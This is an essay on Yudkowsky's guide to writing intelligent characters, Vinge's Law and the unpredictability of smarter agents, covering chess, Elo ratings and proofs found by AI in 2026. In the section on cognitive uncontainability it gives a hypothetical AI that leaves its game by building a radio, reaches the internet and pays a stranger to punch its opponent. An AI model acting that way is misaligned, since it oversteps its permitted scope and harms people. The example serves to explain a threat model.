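# Yudkowsky's levels of intelligent characters and the problem of depicting superhuman minds

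## Vinge's unwritable story and Yudkowsky's writing guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer on artificial intelligence and decision theory who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the web forum LessWrong. He also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a 122-chapter fan novel that he serialized online from February 2010 to March 2015. In the novel, Harry grows up with an Oxford professor who teaches him science, and he uses experiments to investigate the wizarding world. As the serial neared its end, Yudkowsky wrote a guide for other authors on creating characters who act intelligently, rather than only being called intelligent, as in many stories. He sorts intelligent characters into three levels and explains how to write each. He also discusses an older problem from science fiction, which is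 that an author who invents a mind much better than their own still has to supply its thoughts.

The guide came out as a series of posts on Tumblr. katydee (2014), a LessWrong user, linked to it on 30 December 2014 as *Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters* and reported that Yudkowsky had recently finished it. That was about ten weeks before the last chapter of HPMOR. Vaniver (2016) later linked to the same text as *Yudkowsky's Guide to Writing Intelligent Characters*. A commenter under katydee's post reported that Wildbow, a writer of long web serials, had apparently said on seeing the guide, "I dunno, I just do what feels natural."

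An introduction to Yudkowsky's fiction, posted on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes the guide as a short online book and credits him with helping to start the genre of rationalist fiction. In that genre, characters solve problems by reasoning that the reader can follow and, ideally, use. The introduction contrasts this with Sherlock Holmes and Artemis Fowl, geniuses who explain the answer afterwards. An author can claim any powers of reasoning for a detective who explains afterwards, but has to work out a real solution to a puzzle that the reader could have solved first.

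### Campbell's letter

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who won five Hugo Awards and died in 2024, ran into the problem in 1962, in his last year of high school, when he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he recalls describing the plot to his younger sister, who found it dull except for a preliminary experiment on a chimpanzee. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story first. He planned to write the human story, which he considered the important one, after the chimpanzee story had made him famous.

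The result was "Bookworm, Run!". Its hero is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee who thinks with the help of an optical computer. The computer stays connected by mistake to the United States government's central files, and within six weeks Norman has drawn out their entire contents, about 10<sup>15</sup> bits. He escapes from an underground complex in Michigan, evades an army and works out that a Soviet spy ring is operating nearby. Then he strays too far from his computer, his mind breaks down and the soldiers catch him. According to Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), earlier cyborg stories had given people stronger bodies or troubled their sense of who they were, and a story about a stronger intellect was unusual.

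Norman is a superhuman mind that a high-school student could write. He has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old and would rather read science fiction than study history. Mostly he knows more than the people hunting him but doesn't think better than they do, and half the time the facts overwhelm him. He clearly outthinks them only once, about the spies, and Vinge presents that conclusion as a hunch with little argument behind it. Norman's plan to exploit it by posing as a double agent is naive and fails within a page. The mind that would be really difficult to write would appear just after the ending. A general warns that "we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we", learns that the Soviets have wired up a dog and mean to move on to one of their leaders, and accepts that his own side must do the same to a human. The story stops there, with the world about to become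 "unimaginably different".

John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought and published the story. Author Wars' bibliographic listing, *Bookworm, Run!*, dates its publication to March 1966. Vinge never wrote the sequel. He once tried "something similar", but Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Retellings differ from Vinge's own account. In Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), Campbell turns down a proposed sequel. In *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, a web page from 2005, the letter is worded differently and Campbell includes himself among those who cannot write the story. Vinge's account is more reliable, though he does not describe the rejected piece, gives no date for the letter and quotes only its opening.

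Campbell's reasons are therefore partly guesswork. *YouCannotWriteThatStory* suggests that he may have thought nobody could put superhuman mental processes into terms a human would understand, or that he knew how badly plots suffer when one character far outclasses the rest. It also suggests that he may only have meant Vinge could not sell the story to him. Vinge took the letter as a lesson in craft, and his reading is supported by the fact that Campbell had written his own story about a superman, "The Idealists", but kept the character in disguise. So Campbell probably had no objection to the subject, only to showing such a mind at work.

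Classics of Science Fiction calls the reasoning silly. It argues that Campbell's magazine had described space travel decades before NASA existed and atomic bombs before 1945, so a writer shouldn't need to have experienced superintelligence to describe it. The comparison is fair for descriptions from outside. An author can write that a ship reached Mars without designing its engine, or that a woman found a plan nobody else had thought of without working out the plan. But readers who don't expect a working engine may well want to hear the plan.

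Vinge concluded that authors should keep superhuman characters out of scenes that would require the author to produce the character's plan. The characters can stay offstage, where the reader sees only the effects of their actions. They can appear as children whose powers are not yet full-grown, as in Wilmar Shiras's *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, with a reason to act like everybody else. Vinge added that the superman could be senile, an option Campbell had never mentioned to him. He had seen an episode of the television comedy *Quark* do this amusingly. Norman, with his nine-year-old's temperament, already fits the advice about children.

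### From one character to the future

Vinge drew a larger conclusion from the same episode. A writer of technical science fiction usually takes the present world, adds an invention and works out what people would do with it. If the invention is a mind better than the writer's, the writer can't work out what happens next, because that depends on what the mind decides. Vinge wrote that he had tried a straightforward extrapolation and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He called the corresponding moment in history a kind of singularity, the mathematical term for a point where a function stops behaving normally, because extrapolation fails there and people need new models. In his comparison, Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could. A writer can at best approach that moment.

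This passage follows "Bookworm, Run!" in both the 1987 collection *True Names... and Other Dangers* and the later one. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt at the idea in print. Vinge (1993) made the full argument a decade later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, telling a NASA-sponsored symposium that minds smarter than humans would build still smarter ones, faster each time. He expected the first smarter-than-human minds between 2005 and 2030. He traced the notion to the mathematicians John von Neumann and I. J. Good. Von Neumann had used the word "singularity", though Vinge thought he meant ordinary progress speeding up.

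In that essay Vinge suggests that science-fiction writers may have been the first to feel the effect, since their job was to tell specific stories about what technology would do. They came to sense "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to beings they could not write about. Vinge himself still tries to say something about that future. About what happens a month or two after the event, he says he has only analogies, and then he uses them, for instance by asking how humans treat animals. The limit on novelists therefore rules out the step-by-step forecast that a plot needs, but not necessarily every claim about the future.

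### Vinge's Law

Yudkowsky made Campbell's refusal into a general rule. The entry *Vinge's Law* on Arbital, a reference site for mathematics and AI alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives his rephrasing as "Characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors." To know how a much smarter character would think, an author would have to be that smart.

An author has to write down what a character decides to do, so the character can only make moves the author can think of. If the best move is one the author could never find, the author's own best idea takes its place. The law therefore applies to the thinking that a reader sees. It doesn't limit what the narrator can claim, since anyone can write that a character is the cleverest person alive.

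Campbell and Vinge were talking about supermen. Yudkowsky's version also covers a novelist of ordinary ability who wants to write a brilliant general or a great detective. In those cases the word "significantly" matters a great deal. Arbital cites the novelist Larry Niven's remark that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. An author can thus portray a mind that is merely fast, which Vinge called weak superhumanity in his 1993 essay. Strong superhumanity, which means thinking of a better kind, is much harder to portray. Vinge again uses the example of a dog, doubting that its mind, run at enormous speed, would produce any human insight even after a thousand years of dog life.

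According to Arbital's quotations from the guide, Yudkowsky names three devices that allow "a limited violation" of the law, and adds that an author "cannot get something for nothing". An author can also borrow other people's thinking, as when a novelist who plays chess badly gives a fictional champion the moves of a real one. A character's intelligence is therefore limited by all the thinking the author can draw on, which may far exceed what the author could do alone. Campbell's "neither can anyone else" describes the harder case, where the character is supposed to surpass every person the author could borrow from.

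Outside fiction, the same idea is called Vinge's principle, the claim that in complicated domains a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact actions of a more intelligent one.

### The genius in films

If a character's intelligence has to come from somebody's work, a writer can try to skip the work and show only the outward signs of intelligence. Yudkowsky accuses Hollywood of this. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the signs: a fancy vocabulary, perhaps a British accent, a stock of memorized science facts, and no luck in romance. Yudkowsky and Soares say such characters lack accurate predictions and plans that work. They can easily imagine a film in which a ten-year-old checkmates Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, by playing moves too illogical for a professional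 to expect. They also think an actually competent character would get in the way of the "idiot plot", a story that moves forward only because somebody does something stupid at a convenient moment.

Writing teachers had noticed the stereotype before. Writers Helping Writers' *Character Trait Entry* (2011), a page of advice on intelligent characters, warns against the socially awkward genius, the know-it-all schoolgirl and the lonely computer wizard. It suggests changing the character's looks, since a nerd need not have greasy hair and glasses. That change would not satisfy Yudkowsky, because the character would still have no good ideas. A screenwriter can likewise give a character an accent without any thought. In the guide, as Arbital quotes it, Yudkowsky writes that one can read everything wrong with the film genius as "absolute laziness", an attempt to depict genius with "literally zero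 cognitive work".

The charge is too sweeping as a verdict on films. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares surveys them, and a reader commenting on Vaniver's link post said the horror film *Oculus* meets many of the guide's standards. Screenwriters also have reasons other than laziness for using these signs. They have about two hours, they usually can't show a character's thoughts, and an audience can recognize a clever character within seconds from a large vocabulary. The charge holds up better as a diagnosis, because none of the listed signs requires the writer to solve anything, so a script can contain all of them without having a character who thinks well.

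Yudkowsky describes three levels of intelligent character that a writer could create instead. A Level 1 character pursues their own goals sensibly, even when that spoils the author's plot. A Level 2 character solves problems cleverly, using means the reader can see were available. A Level 3 character uses methods of thought that are also sound in real life, so readers can learn them.

Vinge's Law hardly applies to the first of these. In the passages that Chad Nauseam's *Writing Advice* copies from the guide, Yudkowsky says that such characters need not do "super-amazing clever things" and are only "trying in routine ways to optimize their own life". Any author can do that much thinking for a character by asking what they themselves would do in the same situation. The law starts to constrain authors at Level 2, where the character needs a solution that most readers will miss and the author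 has to find it first.

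## The three levels and how each is written

### Level 1: what would this person do?

To write a Level 1 character, an author lists what the character wants and knows at that moment, then asks what a person with those goals and that knowledge would do, regardless of what the plot needs. For example, a girl who hears footsteps in the cellar doesn't know that she is in a horror story. If she has a telephone, most people in her place would call the police, which would end the story early.

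Plots tend to need characters who get into trouble, which sensible people mostly avoid. Gretta, who interviewed Yudkowsky for *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore* (2025), says a major flaw of many books about young wizards is that nobody asks an adult for help. Yudkowsky's answer was to give the children good reasons to distrust the adults. After watching the headmaster, Dumbledore, set fire to a chicken, Harry won't go to him for sane advice. Professor McGonagall tells Harry she doesn't want to hear anything bad about the Defence Professor, Quirrell, who is secretly the villain Voldemort. She has a reason too, because the post is cursed and Harry's mischief has made her panic about the curse.

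Yudkowsky originally planned for Harry to escape from Azkaban, the wizards' prison, by riding a rocket made by Transfiguration, the magic that turns one thing into another, with no other help. Then he realized that the ride would kill Harry. He could have decreed that Harry survived, but he thought readers wouldn't believe it, and Harry, who could see the danger as well as Yudkowsky could, would never have tried it. In the published chapters, Harry straps the rocket to a broomstick. Gretta pointed out that this reverses the usual difficulty, since Yudkowsky was trying to get his hero out of trouble. If a character won't take foolish risks, the author can't use them to get him into trouble or out of it.

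The second case is closer to the usual pattern. Quirrell needs Hermione in open conflict with Draco Malfoy, so that he can give her a false memory of trying to kill Draco and have the authorities arrest her. This looked easy in the first drafts, but Hermione, as Yudkowsky had written her, would not do something evil even if somebody tricked her into thinking she had a reason. Yudkowsky needed several extra chapters to bring about the conflict. He added a society of girls who fight school bullies, which was not in his outline. When the girls proved too sensible to take the risks he wanted, he pushed them harder with a mysterious note and a member who had more firepower than anyone expected. By the time the arrest comes, it follows at least loosely from things Hermione chose to do.

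Yudkowsky changed Hermione's circumstances, although letting her lose her temper for one chapter would have been much quicker. Readers had spent dozens of chapters learning how she makes decisions, and after an unexplained lapse they would have had no reason to expect her next decision to follow from her goals. Changing the circumstances keeps her way of deciding intact and lets readers check whether the pressure was enough. The new circumstances also need causes. Someone needs a reason to send the note, so Quirrell had to scheme harder than Yudkowsky had first planned.

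An author using this method can still reach almost any event, but getting there may take many pages. Many readers found the chapters about the bullies dull. One also asked why McGonagall, who plainly cares about her students' safety, lets the bullying go on. That is a fair use of Yudkowsky's own test on a character he was paying less attention to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky prefers to balance a strong hero by strengthening the opposition, whereas writing manuals often recommend giving the hero a weakness. He told Gretta that a less well-advised author might have made Harry clueless about other people's emotions. In January 2010, shortly before HPMOR began, he posted his First Law of Fanfiction: "You can't make Frodo a Jedi without giving Sauron the Death Star." In HPMOR, Hermione beats Harry in every class except broomstick riding, Draco has had good training, and Quirrell is an older and more evil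 version of Harry.

Characters written this way can still make mistakes, and Yudkowsky recommends giving them errors that the author once made for good reasons and can still sympathize with. *On rationalist fiction* (2015), a blog post that restates the guide's rules and disputes some of them, objects that clear thinking depends on food, time, energy and freedom from stress, so characters who are rational all the time are unrealistic. It adds that their stories risk becoming a predictable game in which each side always makes the safest move. This is a good objection to characters who only calculate, but it is weaker against Level 1 as Yudkowsky describes it, because an exhausted, frightened man who acts like one passes the test. The post suggests a remedy that fits Yudkowsky's method well. If a character's rage will matter to the plot, the author should show the character enraged earlier,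 in a scene where nothing depends on it.

A harsher critic, the pseudonymous Tumblr reviewer su3su2u1, thinks HPMOR fails at Level 1 for nearly everyone except its leads. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, su3su2u1 complains that the wizarding world makes little sense and that its people behave foolishly to serve as foils for Harry. In an early chapter, for example, Harry learns that the wizards' bank will mint silver into coins for a fee of about five percent, and that it exchanges silver for gold at a rate far from the one outside. He could therefore buy silver with gold in the ordinary world, have the bank mint it, swap the coins for more gold than he started with, and repeat. A sensible banker would have noticed this long ago. su3su2u1 calls the scene lazy because Yudkowsky built a foolish system and then gave his hero an easy win for spotting it.

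Yudkowsky's general defence is that a writer of fan fiction inherits the setting. J. K. Rowling invented Azkaban, and millions of her readers accepted that a society might run such a prison. su3su2u1 answers that Rowling's books never explain minting in detail, so the bank's foolishness is Yudkowsky's own. The charge seems right about institutions like the bank but weaker for the main cast. Yudkowsky told Gretta that he went through the characters one by one looking for a way to make each "awesome", and su3su2u1's own complaint is that Quirrell, rather than Harry, is almost the only person in the book who drives events.

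### Level 2: answers the reader could have found

Arbital lists three devices from the guide for supplying a Level 2 character's solutions. The author can use earlier chapters to plant what the character will need to solve a problem on the spot. The author can also limit the puzzles to ones the character is able to solve, so that the character appears to cope with whatever comes along. Finally, the author can decree that a good-looking idea works, even though many such ideas fail in real life.

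Suppose a novelist wants a kidnapped piano tuner to escape from a cellar. The novelist tries forty ideas over a month, and thirty-nine fail. Setting fire to the door would suffocate the tuner, for example, and the guard has no reason to believe she is suddenly ill. The idea that works uses her tuning lever, a handle with a socket that grips the small square pins inside a piano. The novelist goes back to chapter two and adds a scene in which she tunes the family's piano and puts the lever in her coat. The novelist also gives the cellar a coal hatch, held shut by small square-headed bolts. In chapter nine, the tuner feels the bolts in the dark and takes out the lever ten seconds later.

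That scene uses all three devices. The lever is the planted object. The cellar is a chosen puzzle, because the novelist would have had the kidnappers use a bank vault if the forty ideas had included a way out of a vault but none out of a cellar. The novelist also decides that the bolts are the right size and have not rusted solid.

The tuner's only idea works, although just one in forty of the novelist's did. If she does the same in three more chapters, she will have succeeded four times in a row, which someone guessing at the novelist's rate would manage about once in two and a half million attempts. Readers never see the failures, so they reasonably conclude that she is much cleverer than anyone they know. Yudkowsky writes that an author can sometimes get out more character intelligence "than you put in as labor".

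But the novelist still has to do the work. It takes only a few words to say that a character thought of something in ten seconds when it took the novelist a month, which is why speed is easier to fake than quality of thought, as Larry Niven noticed. The novelist can't plant an idea that never came up among the forty.

Knowing the answer in advance also makes an author a poor judge of the puzzle. Readers asked Yudkowsky how he kept HPMOR's time-travel plots straight, and he told Gretta that it was easier than it looked, since readers had to juggle several explanations while he only had to follow the true one. But this also led him to miss a false explanation that the text supported. Early in the book, Harry feels a sense of doom near Quirrell, and in chapters close by he reflects that time-reversed matter would look like antimatter and explode on touching ordinary matter. Some readers put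 these together and made the well-supported but wrong deduction that Quirrell was Harry from the future. Yudkowsky said he would have removed the clue if he had noticed it. An author who wants a fair puzzle probably needs test readers who don't know the solution.

#### The final exam

HPMOR's ending is the best-known test of this. Voldemort and his followers have Harry at wandpoint, and Yudkowsky asked his readers to find a way out before he posted the next chapter. In his solution, Harry uses Transfiguration to make a thread too fine to see and kills the followers with it. su3su2u1 objects that the story had never properly defined what Transfiguration could do, and cites the fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson's rule that an author may solve problems with magic only to the extent that readers understand it. By that standard, an author must both mention an object or power in advance and make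 its limits clear, or readers can't tell a brilliant use from an arbitrary one. The tuning lever meets the standard because readers already know what turning a bolt involves.

Yudkowsky defends the ending as fair because the book foreshadows it from the first sentence. But in a 2020 podcast he called it the novel's largest literary flaw, because a puzzle about finding a creative use for known facts was too slight for the book's themes. By the time he realized this, too much of the plot led to that solution for him to change it.

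Another reader thought Harry wins too easily and preferred the end of *Veil of Darkness*, a video game in which an ordinary man defeats a thousand-year-old vampire through long preparation. He nails the vampire's coffin shut, wears garlic, and temporarily blinds himself so the vampire can't control his mind. Somebody answered that a sensible vampire would have spent the thousand years protecting the coffin and finding a way around garlic, and that an enemy who has prepared for everything foreseeable will most likely lose to a surprise. So a surprise victory is a defensible ending when both opponents are intelligent. The first reader still has a point about effort, because hard problems usually take a lot of work, and a single clever move doesn't show that work.

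#### When cleverness becomes omniscience

The author's power to decree that a plan succeeds is the easiest of the three devices to abuse. In *Death Note*, a manga written by Tsugumi Ohba, a student named Light owns a notebook that kills anybody whose name he writes in it, and a detective known as L hunts him. Each plans around what the other will guess. Such plots invite the complaint that the planner is seeing the future instead of being clever. If a plan depends on five guesses about other people, and each guess is eighty percent likely to be right, the plan works about one time in three, but an author can make it work every time. In HPMOR, Draco's father has taught him a rule against this, which is that a plan can require at most three things to go right, and in practice only two.

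FA Comiczine's *Death Note*, a review of the manga, defends Ohba by pointing out that readers see both men's thoughts, which makes cheating harder to hide. The reviewer found no case in which a character deduces something he couldn't have. That is one reviewer's judgment, but it rests on the right test. A prediction is fair if the character had the evidence for it, however impressive the result. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *How to Write Deep Characters*, a reader similarly praised HPMOR for avoiding "omniscience leakage", in which characters know things that only their author could know. Writers can prevent this by keeping a separate record of what each character knows, which Level 1 already requires.

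### Level 3: methods that work outside the book

Gwern Branwen's essay *Death Note Anonymity* analyses L's hunt with information theory, which readers could also apply to anonymity in real life. Information theory measures evidence in bits. One bit halves a list of suspects, so picking out one person among seven billion takes about 33 bits. Early in the manga, L stages a television broadcast that he claims is worldwide but shows only in the region around Tokyo. Light kills the man on the screen. L now knows that the killer is among roughly 43 million people, which gives him more than seven of the 33 bits. Branwen argues that Light was always going to leak some information, because any change he makes to the world is evidence about him, and that his only perfect protection was to leave the notebook alone.

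Yudkowsky set out three requirements for such fiction in his essay *Rationalist Fiction* (2009), five years before the guide. The hero's ability must come from training in a systematic method that other people in the story also use, rather than from a rare natural gift. The author must tell readers at least some of the method's principles. And readers must see the hero using those principles while making a decision, rather than hearing a triumphant explanation afterwards.

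His main example is *The World of Null-A* and its sequels, by A. E. van Vogt. Their hero, Gilbert Gosseyn, has trained in a discipline based on General Semantics, a real system devised by Alfred Korzybski. Korzybski coined the phrase "The map is not the territory." In one exercise, which readers can try right away, Gosseyn consciously distinguishes between two things that share a name, such as one rose and another. The other example is Marc Stiegler's *David's Sling*, whose heroes, the Zetetics, also get their abilities from training that the book partly explains. In 2009 Yudkowsky could think of no other science fiction or fantasy that met the full standard, and he asked for suggestions.

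He had ruled out Sherlock Holmes, whom he called "a mutant superhero" because Holmes finds the right clues and completes long chains of deduction by what amounts to magic. A commenter defended Holmes by pointing out that he usually astonishes a client with a small deduction and then explains it, which gives readers a pattern to apply to the main mystery, where the clues are in the text. That makes Holmes a reasonable teacher of attention to detail. His most famous maxim, that once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth, however improbable, is less reliable. Arthur Conan Doyle could make sure that Holmes never wrongly ruled out an explanation or failed to think of the right one. Other commenters replied that outside a story, it is often more likely that you have made one of these mistakes.

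The maxim shows why a Level 3 author must know a real technique before starting. The three devices can make a plan succeed in the story, but they can't make a way of thinking work for a reader who tries it. The author can borrow the technique. Van Vogt drew on Korzybski, and Stiegler drew on the engineer Eric Drexler and the economist Robin Hanson. Even then, a method may be hard to pass on. One commenter recommended R. Scott Bakker's *Prince of Nothing* novels, whose hero has had years of rationalist training, and described a strong feeling of "I could do that" that lasts "right up until I actually try". Another reader found mostly techniques for charming people in them.

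*On rationalist fiction* accuses Yudkowsky of ignoring a tradition of Japanese series, such as *Spiral* and *Umineko*, that had long set rational heroes against rational enemies. The post is right that he didn't invent the battle of wits. But a battle of wits only needs Level 2 characters, and the post doesn't show that viewers learn a method from these series.

#### Can a character teach reasoning?

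Yudkowsky turned to fiction because he worried that his two years of writing nonfiction about rationality had passed on very little skill. He explains this in *Hero Licensing* (2017), an imagined conversation between himself at two ages and a skeptic. He argues that nonfiction conveys facts while fiction conveys experiences, so a novel might show readers what trying to be rational is like from the inside. He reports that HPMOR drew a gold medalist from the International Mathematical Olympiad to workshops at his institute, which is evidence that the book inspires people but not that it improves their reasoning.

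*On rationalist fiction*, however, finds it presumptuous to present a character's internal monologue as a model of rational thought, and suggests treating such passages as exercises in critical thinking and rhetoric that benefit the author as much as the reader. A reader who copied the invented piano tuner would learn to trust a first idea. Her monologue would go from the bolts to the lever in two sentences, but the reasoning that actually found the lever took a month and was mostly failure.

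su3su2u1 makes the complaint about Harry in particular: he looks at something, thinks hard and knows the answer, with little of the testing that science depends on. su3su2u1 adds that most of the scientific references are wrong, and that a boy who has just discovered magic should have little confidence in expectations formed without it, yet his snap conclusions keep turning out right. The review allows that some of the errors may be deliberate, as Harry is eleven. It replies that readers then have no way of knowing when to believe him.

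HPMOR may do better at teaching people what to avoid. *Rationalist fiction brainstorming funtimes*, a post that collects ideas for new stories, notes that many of the novel's most memorable moments are about biases and that fewer model good thinking. Its other example, *Luminosity*, retells *Twilight* with a heroine who keeps asking what she wants, what she has, and how to use the second to get the first. The objection about monologues applies less to lessons like these, because readers can look for a bias in their own decisions, or ask themselves the heroine's questions, without relying on a plot that the author arranged to come out right.

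## Why a smarter mind's exact actions cannot be predicted

Vinge's principle is the counterpart of Vinge's Law for real agents. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, it holds only in domains too complicated for perfect play. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, is the standard example of an agent whose exact moves a weaker agent cannot predict.

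### The copying argument

If you could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, in your head and within the time a game allows, you could play those moves against Kasparov and do as well as Deep Blue did. A weaker player can't do that well, and so can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves. Deep Blue's programmers therefore gave up the ability to predict its exact moves when they made it better at chess than they were.

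The argument is hard to fault, but it only rules out predicting every move. A much weaker player can still predict many of them, and even a beginner knows what comes next when a king in check has one legal way out. Someone might guess nine moves in ten correctly and still lose every game because of the tenth. Wrong guesses explain why you are weaker only if they are worse moves than the ones played. If Deep Blue picks one of two equally good moves and you guess the other, you lose nothing by playing your guess.

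The argument from copying also assumes that anyone who knows the right action can perform it. This holds in chess, where anyone can move the piece, but a spectator may correctly predict every element of a gymnast's routine without being able to do any of them. The argument therefore applies to skill at choosing actions but not to skill at carrying them out.

A reader commenting on Arbital's entry asked whether anyone with Deep Blue's program, a pencil and enough paper could compute its moves by hand. In principle they could, but Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, so a person working day and night at one position a minute would need about 68,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its computation. That person would arrive at Deep Blue's move and, in a game slow enough to allow it, would also play as well as Deep Blue. The copying argument therefore still holds, but the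 principle applies only to a predictor who must work without the machine's help and finish in time to use the answer. The commenter also suspected that Deep Blue is only faster than people, not more intelligent, which may be right but doesn't make its next move any easier to predict during a game.

Another way around the principle is to use a record of the machine's past behavior. If a chess program always gives the same reply to the same position, an opponent could play it thousands of times, find a line that beats it and memorize it. The opponent would then know every move the program will make in that game, while still being far worse at chess than the program.

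### Rich domains

Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that a person can learn the right reply to each, and even a perfect player can only draw against someone who has. That person can also list every sound move the perfect player might make, and has to guess only which of the equally sound moves it will choose. AISafety.info's article *What is Vingean uncertainty?* points out that anyone who memorized the tree of all possible chess games could be just as certain of not losing at chess, but nobody can come close to doing that.

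Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a domain rich if more computing power keeps producing better solutions. A domain can have many options without being rich. A safe with a ten-digit combination has ten billion possible settings, but a wrong guess gives no hint of the right one, so a genius turning the dial will on average open it no sooner than a child.

In a rich domain, a much better thinker will consider options that never occur to you. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls a mind uncontainable when an observer can't hold all its possible strategies in their own head. Whether a mind is uncontainable depends on the domain. A novice can't think of every strategy a chess program might use on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and tip the board over. Even a tic-tac-toe player is uncontainable if it can act outside the game. Yudkowsky imagines one that turns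 its own transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face.

Surprising behaviour doesn't prove superior intelligence. Yudkowsky notes that a program may surprise humans by searching among options they handle badly, even if it is less competent than they are overall.

### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Chess ratings give a measure of what remains predictable. In the Elo system, the difference between two ratings determines the share of the points that each player should expect, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. A player whose rating is *d* points lower than the opponent's should expect

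E = 1/(1 + 10<sup>d/400</sup>)

When a club player rated 1,500 plays a grandmaster rated 2,800, *d* is 1,300 and E is about 0.06%, which amounts to one draw in roughly 900 games and losses in all the others. The club player can be almost certain of losing before the game starts. But if they had a 50% chance of guessing each of the grandmaster's moves, they would guess all the moves in a forty-move game only about once in a trillion games.

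Vingean uncertainty combines confidence about the result with doubt about the steps. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than some lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell them apart by their moves. In any position, he would guess the same move for either player, the best one he could find. His belief changes only his prediction of who will win.

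Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is sure enough of arriving to get into the car. He can expect to arrive without knowing where the ride starts, but he must know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city.

Being unable to predict the moves is not enough to justify this confidence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move, you write down how likely Deep Blue is to choose each legal option, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your odds. You would therefore give the same odds for the next move whether you were playing Deep Blue or RandomBlue. But suppose that ten times in a game, your opponent has six moves that look equally good to you, and only one of them avoids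 a losing position. If Deep Blue's search finds that move every time, it survives. RandomBlue has a one in six chance each time, and about a one in sixty million chance of getting through all ten.

How you should interpret a surprising move also depends on which program played it. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, you should expect to lose sooner, because its search rated that move above all the ones you preferred. The same move from RandomBlue is most likely as bad as it looks. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out where every move leads without knowing what kind of program chose it, but everyone else has to rely on what they know about the opponent.

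### Finding an answer and recognizing one

A player who failed to foresee a move may still see why it wins once it is played. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced mathematical proofs that were a harder test of this difference between predicting something and understanding it afterward.

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is almost certainly intractable. The proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that mechanically checks every step of a formal proof. The next day, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood more than a few of the proofs, if any. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he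 had known her, found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help. It uses a new kind of code that she called "some alien craziness".

So people could know that the proof was correct before they knew why it worked. But Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that somebody still has to check that the statement translated into Lean is the one people meant to prove. He expects humans to eventually produce enlightening versions of the proofs.

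In November this happened faster with the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which implies that quantum computers have no exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved the conjecture. A day later, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) published *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, which explains the proof in four main steps and connects each to earlier mathematics. They had received the proof beforehand and used Anthropic's public models while working to understand it.

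None of this shows that people could not have found these proofs. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) thinks humans would very likely have proved his conjecture given some more years. The evidence is only that people had not proved it in the seventeen years since he and Andris Ambainis posed it, and that experts could follow the proof once they had it.

Both conjectures turned out as their supporters expected, so Moshkovitz and Aaronson had predicted what a successful proof would show, but not its steps. With matrix multiplication, many experts were wrong even about the result. The number ω describes how quickly the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that ω is 2. On 24 November OpenAI proved that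 it is 9/4. Someone who trusted an AI to settle the question could have predicted that it would without knowing the answer.

Solutions are unusually easy to recognize in mathematics, because people agree on the rules in advance and a machine can check any proof against them. In other fields, a solution may depend on facts the observer doesn't know. Yudkowsky's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. They would understand a plan to bring in water from the river and run it over nearby surfaces. But they wouldn't recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they don't know that a compressed gas cools as it expands. Anyone could feel the cold air once the machine was running, but someone would have to agree to switch it on first. Yudkowsky calls a mind strongly uncontainable if it can win by means that others couldn't invent and wouldn't recognize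 in advance.

### When the predictor has to be smarter

By the copying argument, anyone who can predict all of a player's moves can play at least as well as that player. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a predictor may need to be much better than the player. He was writing about GPTs, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT, which learn by predicting the next piece of text. Some engineers assumed that a model trained on human writing could never become more intelligent than the writers.

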